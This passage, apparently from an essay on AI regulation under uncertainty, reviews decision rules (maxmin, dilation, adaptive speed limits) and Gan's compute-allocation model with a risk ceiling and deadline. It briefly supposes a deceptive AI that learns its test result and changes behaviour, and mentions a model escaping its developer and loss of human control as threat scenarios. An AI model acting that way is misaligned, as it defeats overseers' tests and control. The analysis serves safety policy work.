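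The fullest proposal comes from Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. AI companies publish policies that say which dangerous capabilities would make them add safeguards or stop a deployment. Mengesha thinks these policies work reasonably well inside one company but could fail when a crisis spans several companies or types of hazard. For instance, they lack a clear response to a model that escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself.

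He proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

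This is stress-testing similar to Lempert's, but Mengesha focuses mainly on what happens after prevention fails rather than on whether to accept a solution. Better preparation could still affect that decision. If it raised the score of a failed solution from 0 to 50, the break-even probability would double from 10 to 20 percent. Preparation would make no difference if the failure left nobody able to respond.

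Most other work on AI futures uses a few scenarios. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), these typically contrast a slow takeoff, in which AI improves continuously and visibly, with a fast one, in which it leaps ahead before outsiders notice. Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, follow a single path in great detail. Supporters like the detail because it forces critics to say which step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a chain of plausible steps can still be implausible as a whole. An exploratory model could vary each step separately and show which ones affect the decision.

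Girven describes a larger exercise, 52 sessions of a tabletop game about crises caused by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Policymakers, researchers and business leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours on nine scenarios. Games like this show where people hesitate and what plans they lack, and a computer model would miss both. But nine scenarios cannot cover all the combinations of conditions in which a policy might fail.

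*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) is closer in technique. It proposes simulating an AI system's decisions across many environments, values and constraints, and judging the system by the whole distribution of results. The simulations would test how the AI chooses, so they could provide evidence about *p*, but they would not determine what a regulator should do while experts still disagree about *p*.

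No published study seems to have used robust decision making to model the choice between accepting and rejecting an alignment solution. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence could be a starting point. He finds the best launch date for each combination of assumptions, whereas Lempert's method would test a single plan against every combination.

On Bostrom's figures for existing people, waiting two years before launching adds years of life, compared with launching immediately, if the starting risk is above a certain threshold. That threshold is about 21 percent if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, about 6 percent if it removes half, and about 70 percent if it removes a hundredth. Waiting therefore does worse than an immediate launch whenever the starting risk is below 20 percent and safety work removes less than a tenth of the remaining risk each year.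 People who disagree about the starting risk could at least see that they also need to find out how quickly safety research progresses.

A serious study would have to add rivals, partial failures, future generations and the chance of catching a failure in time. It would also need ranges for these inputs narrow enough to be useful, but the experts who would have to supply them disagree about *p*.

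## Worst-case rules when the decision can be revisited

The accept-or-reject table treats both choices as final, but someone who rejects a method today will usually face the choice again later, with a better method or more evidence. On Bostrom's figures, waiting is worth the table's 90 only if a safe launch follows within a little over four years, and it is worth 2.9 if no launch ever comes. If no method is ever perfect, someone who follows maximin will wait forever and get 2.9, not the 90 they used to justify waiting.

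Maxmin expected utility is less extreme, because good evidence could bring the highest credible value of *p* below 10 percent, and someone following the rule would then accept. But evidence can also influence them in a way that is hard to defend.

### Free evidence with a single probability

Suppose *p* is 8 percent and a free test is equally likely to come back green, which lowers *p* to 0, or blue, which raises it to 16 percent. Without the test, the decision-maker accepts, which is worth 92. With it, they accept after green, which is worth 100, and reject after blue, which is worth 90. The average is 95, so the test is worth 3 points.

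In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who has a single probability function and updates it by Bayes' rule. Bradley and Steele (2016) explain why in *Can free evidence be bad?*. Someone who looks at the evidence before choosing can pick the best option for each possible result, instead of one option for all of them. If no result would change their choice, they lose nothing by looking. The result may be bad news, but before they look, they should expect to do at least as well as they would without looking.

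### Dilation

Now suppose an inspection tool sorts the systems trained with a method into green and blue types, with half in each. Everyone agrees that the method fails in 8 percent of systems overall, but nobody knows how the failures divide between the types. If all the failures are in one type, that type fails 16 percent of the time and the other never fails. After either result, *p* could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 16 percent.

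| | Lowest expected utility before the test | Lowest expected utility after either result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 92 | 84 |
| Reject | 90 | 90 |

Someone who follows maxmin expected utility would accept without the test but reject after either a green or a blue result. They can work out in advance that seeing the result will leave them with 90 instead of 92, so they should be willing to give up anything less than 2 points to avoid seeing it, even though the test is free.

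Statisticians use the term *dilation* for cases where a set of probabilities becomes wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes an extreme case in which a person knows the exact probability of an event, makes an observation, and then can't rule out any probability from 0 to 1. If the known probability was close to 0 or 1, ignoring the observation leads to much better decisions.

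Dilation on its own can be reasonable. Before the test, it doesn't matter how the failures divide between the two types, because a high rate in one means a low rate in the other. It matters once the decision-maker knows that this system is green. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, think the trouble comes from combining dilation with a worst-case rule. In the example, the decision-maker rejects after green for fear that all the failures are green, and would have rejected after blue for fear that all of them are blue, although these fears cannot both be correct.

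Some of the other rules do better. The milder version of minimax regret, which compares the midpoint of the set with the break-even probability, accepts both before and after the test, because the midpoint stays at 8 percent. The stricter version, which compares the decision-maker with someone who knows whether the solution works, switches from accepting to rejecting. Maximality requires accepting before the test and permits either choice afterwards. Bradley and Steele prove that such a permissive rule can allow a person to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and they prefer it to maxmin for that reason.

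### Keeping to a plan, or changing the beliefs

One response is to choose a plan before the test and follow it. Always accepting is worth exactly 92, and always rejecting is worth 90. Accepting only after a green result could be worth as little as 87, if all the failures test green. Always accepting therefore has the best worst case.

Grünwald and Halpern defend such plans by imagining a game against a bookie who wants the decision-maker to lose. If the bookie has to fix how the failures divide before the test, accepting is the best reply both before and after the result is known. If the bookie can wait for the result and then put all the failures in that type, the decision-maker should reject. In this second game the test does harm, because it helps the bookie more than the decision-maker.

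In an ordinary inspection, nobody moves the failures around afterwards, so the game where the bookie goes first seems right. A deceptive AI that learned its test result and changed its behaviour would be more like the bookie who waits.

Keeping to the plan may still be difficult. A regulator who has just seen a green result would have to accept a method that might fail 16 percent of the time, and justify accepting it by citing what would have been true if the result had been blue. Elga's question about why an earlier plan should bind anyone applies here too.

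Another response is to restrict which sets of probabilities a person may hold. In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a condition called *rectangularity*. Roughly, if a set allows some value of *p* after green and some value after blue, it must also allow the two together. The example violates this, because some probabilities in the set put *p* at 16 percent after green and others put it at 16 percent after blue, but none does both. Grünwald and Halpern prove that when the condition holds, and every probability in the set gives every result a nonzero chance, the best plan beforehand is also the best choice afterwards.

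The decision-maker can meet the condition by adding the missing combinations. But then *p* could have been anywhere from 0 to 16 percent before the test, and maxmin would have rejected from the start. This is consistent, but it discards the 8 percent that everyone agreed on. The decision-maker could instead assume that both types fail equally often, which the evidence doesn't support. That keeps *p* at 8 percent but makes the test useless.

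Another option is to change how people update. The standard method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to update each probability in the set separately and keep all the results. A simple alternative is to ignore evidence when nobody knows what it means, which in the example leaves *p* at 8 percent. Grünwald and Halpern show that ignoring evidence is sometimes the best plan for someone guarding against the worst case. In other problems, the best plan is neither to ignore the evidence nor to update on it fully.

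According to *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), the same set of probabilities can dilate under one updating rule and not under another. Some rules can also cause contraction, where the range narrows whatever the evidence is. This is as odd as dilation, since someone who knows that any result will make them more certain seems not to need the result. Each rule also relies on an assumption about why some of the information is missing, so anyone who chooses a rule to avoid dilation also accepts its assumption. Bradley and Steele would keep the standard updating method and change the decision rule.

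Ignoring evidence would be a risky policy for a regulator. Someone would have to decide which test results have no clear meaning, and a company that wanted its method accepted would have a reason to claim that every bad result was unclear.

### An adaptive speed limit

Maxmin has trouble with dilation because it takes the worst case over *p*. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) instead take the worst case over what the firm developing a technology will learn. Their regulator doesn't know this, but has a single probability that the technology is harmful.

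In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale back down. Society benefits from more of the technology if it is good and from less if it is harmful. The firm learns by doing, because scaling up reveals effects, and by waiting, because some effects become clear only with time. Learning by doing can commit society to something harmful, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The regulator sees some of the evidence, and the firm sees at least as much. The regulator can tax or subsidise the firm, or cap how far it scales up.

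An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far the firm may scale the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. The firm pays nothing for staying below the cap. The cap depends on the regulator's evidence, so it may rise quickly after good news and stop rising after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other scheme guarantees society a higher expected payoff across all the ways the firm might learn. The firm might know only what the regulator knows, and then the regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself. If the firm knows more, this can only help, as long as the firm is more willing to take risks than society, either because it bears less of the harm or because it gets more of the gains. If such a firm holds back, its evidence must be bad enough that society would want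 it to hold back too.

In the running example, accepting gains 10 compared with waiting if the solution works and loses 90 if it fails. A firm that bears only half the loss will want to accept whenever *p* is below about 18 percent, while society's limit is 10 percent. Suppose the regulator puts *p* at 8 percent and allows deployment. If the firm discovers that *p* is really 30 percent, it holds back and society is better off. If it discovers that *p* is 12 percent, it deploys even though society would prefer to wait. But the values of *p* the firm might discover must average 8 percent, and the firm holds back only when that helps society, so society still expects at least 92. This guarantee applies to the average, so society can still do worse in a particular case, as it does when *p* is 12 percent.

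The same cap is best if the regulator is also unsure how strongly the firm favours risk. The result doesn't cover a firm that is more cautious than society and might hold back a good technology.

The forerunner of this result is Koh and Sanguanmoo's (2024) model in *Robust Technology Regulation*, in which the firm learns only by doing. The best guarantee in that model comes from a fixed fee for starting research, no further tax on each step, and a hard quota that nobody may exceed. If the regulator learns too, the quota should change with the regulator's beliefs. With a tax but no quota, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be for society, because each step without a disaster can make the firm just optimistic enough to continue when society would prefer to stop. A developer with a long record of clean tests could be in this position.

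The 2026 paper also examines whether a regulator would later want to abandon its own policy. A policy is *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, any replacement that does better for some of the firm's possible preferences and ways of learning would do worse for others. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty. Every policy with that guarantee imposes the same cap, but some also include taxes that fall as the firm approaches the cap, which encourage it to continue after bad news. The regulator would later want to smooth these taxes out, so the policies that include them are not time-consistent.

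A regulator with a speed limit therefore doesn't need to bind itself in advance, as it would with the plan to accept after either test result. But it avoids the problem by starting with a single probability *p* that the technology is harmful, which the firm has to share. If accepting and rejecting are the only options and no more evidence is coming, a regulator who puts *p* at 5 percent sets a cap that allows deployment, and one who puts it at 25 percent sets a cap that forbids it. The theorem supports a particular form of regulation, but how strict that regulation is still depends on the disputed value of *p*. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where to set the limit, and who should set it, to democratic deliberation. The regulator also has to be able to observe how far the firm has scaled and stop it at the cap.

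They also consider a harmful technology that can become safe while people wait, for instance through safety research. The speed limit keeps its advantages if the regulator recalculates the path, but the calculation now depends on how quickly the safety research succeeds.

### Guaranteeing a risk ceiling and a deadline

In Gan's analysis, the main unknown is how productive safety research is. A regulator must choose a rule before learning this, and the rule must keep two promises at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. The *risk ceiling* limits the hazard of an irreversible loss of human control to 0.0492 a month, which is about a 4.8 percent chance each month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The *deadline* requires every level of AI capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake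 the leading lab.

The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A lab's computing power doubles every six months, and the lab normally uses 50 percent of it for research on stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. A month of safety research at the normal share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard at what Gan calls the fitted productivity. Returns diminish, so putting all the computing power into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

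Some combinations of promises are impossible under any rule. Without safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power in safety research, this takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. The lowest productivity at which both promises could hold is therefore:

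17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57 of the fitted value

If productivity might be below 0.57, the regulator cannot guarantee both promises, whatever order the lab does its work in. A real policy would need productivity above 0.57, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the stronger models.

Gan then looks for a policy that comes close to this minimum. In *learn-then-replay*, the lab spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same development research takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the other 87.5 percent goes to safety. Under this policy, both promises hold if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It is not known whether they can hold under any policy when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value.

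At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, so over two years they lose all of the value. The five-year loss looks fairly small only because full service follows.

Cheaper versions need stronger evidence about productivity:

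| Version of learn-then-replay | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5% for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |

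The low chances of catastrophe come from these particular policies. The two promises alone would permit a much higher risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed.

### Defending the lower bound

All these figures rest on forecasters' judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the one year a rival would need to catch up. It also judged that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if governments capped each company's risk. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause in the growth of computing power and calculates the fitted productivity, which is how productive safety research must be to explain the fall from 75 to 40 percent.

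Disagreement over whether the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent doesn't affect the 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If the full-speed period is 36 months instead of 18, those two figures fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the five-year loss to customers rises from 13 to 43 percent.

Whether early safety knowledge works on later models matters much more. If half of it is lost as AI advances over the period, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the fitted value. In that case, later research may be better. If research also becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, a year-long pause reduces the risk most when it starts in month 9, which is closer to Bostrom's advice to build the system first and then pause. But no year-long pause of this kind stays within Gan's ceiling.

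The lower bound on productivity plays the same role here as the highest *p* in maxmin expected utility. If one expert credibly argues that productivity might be half the fitted value, no rule can guarantee both promises. If productivity might be close to zero, the regulator cannot guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. Someone therefore has to defend a lower bound of at least 0.69 before the lab has done the research, and a company that wants permission to continue has an interest in a high one.

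A promise based on the wrong bound can be worse than no promise. Suppose the lab keeps to the ceiling by slowing development whenever the hazard gets too high, and the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. At half the fitted productivity, development runs 25 months late, about twice the delay the deadline allows. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it runs 52 months late, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed because the lab spends so long operating dangerous models.

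Gan's regulator chooses a rule at the start and doesn't revise it. In a companion paper, Gan uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works, and finds that committing early loses little unless safety research also speeds up capability research. In the model with a ceiling and a deadline, revising the rule could greatly reduce the loss. The first two policies in the table are identical for the first 7.5 months. If the regulator learned by then that productivity was at the fitted value, it could switch to the less cautious one, which would cut the five-year loss from 13 to 4.1 percent but raise the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 8 percent. To switch safely, it would have to measure productivity on the weakest models of the period and trust the result to hold for the strongest.
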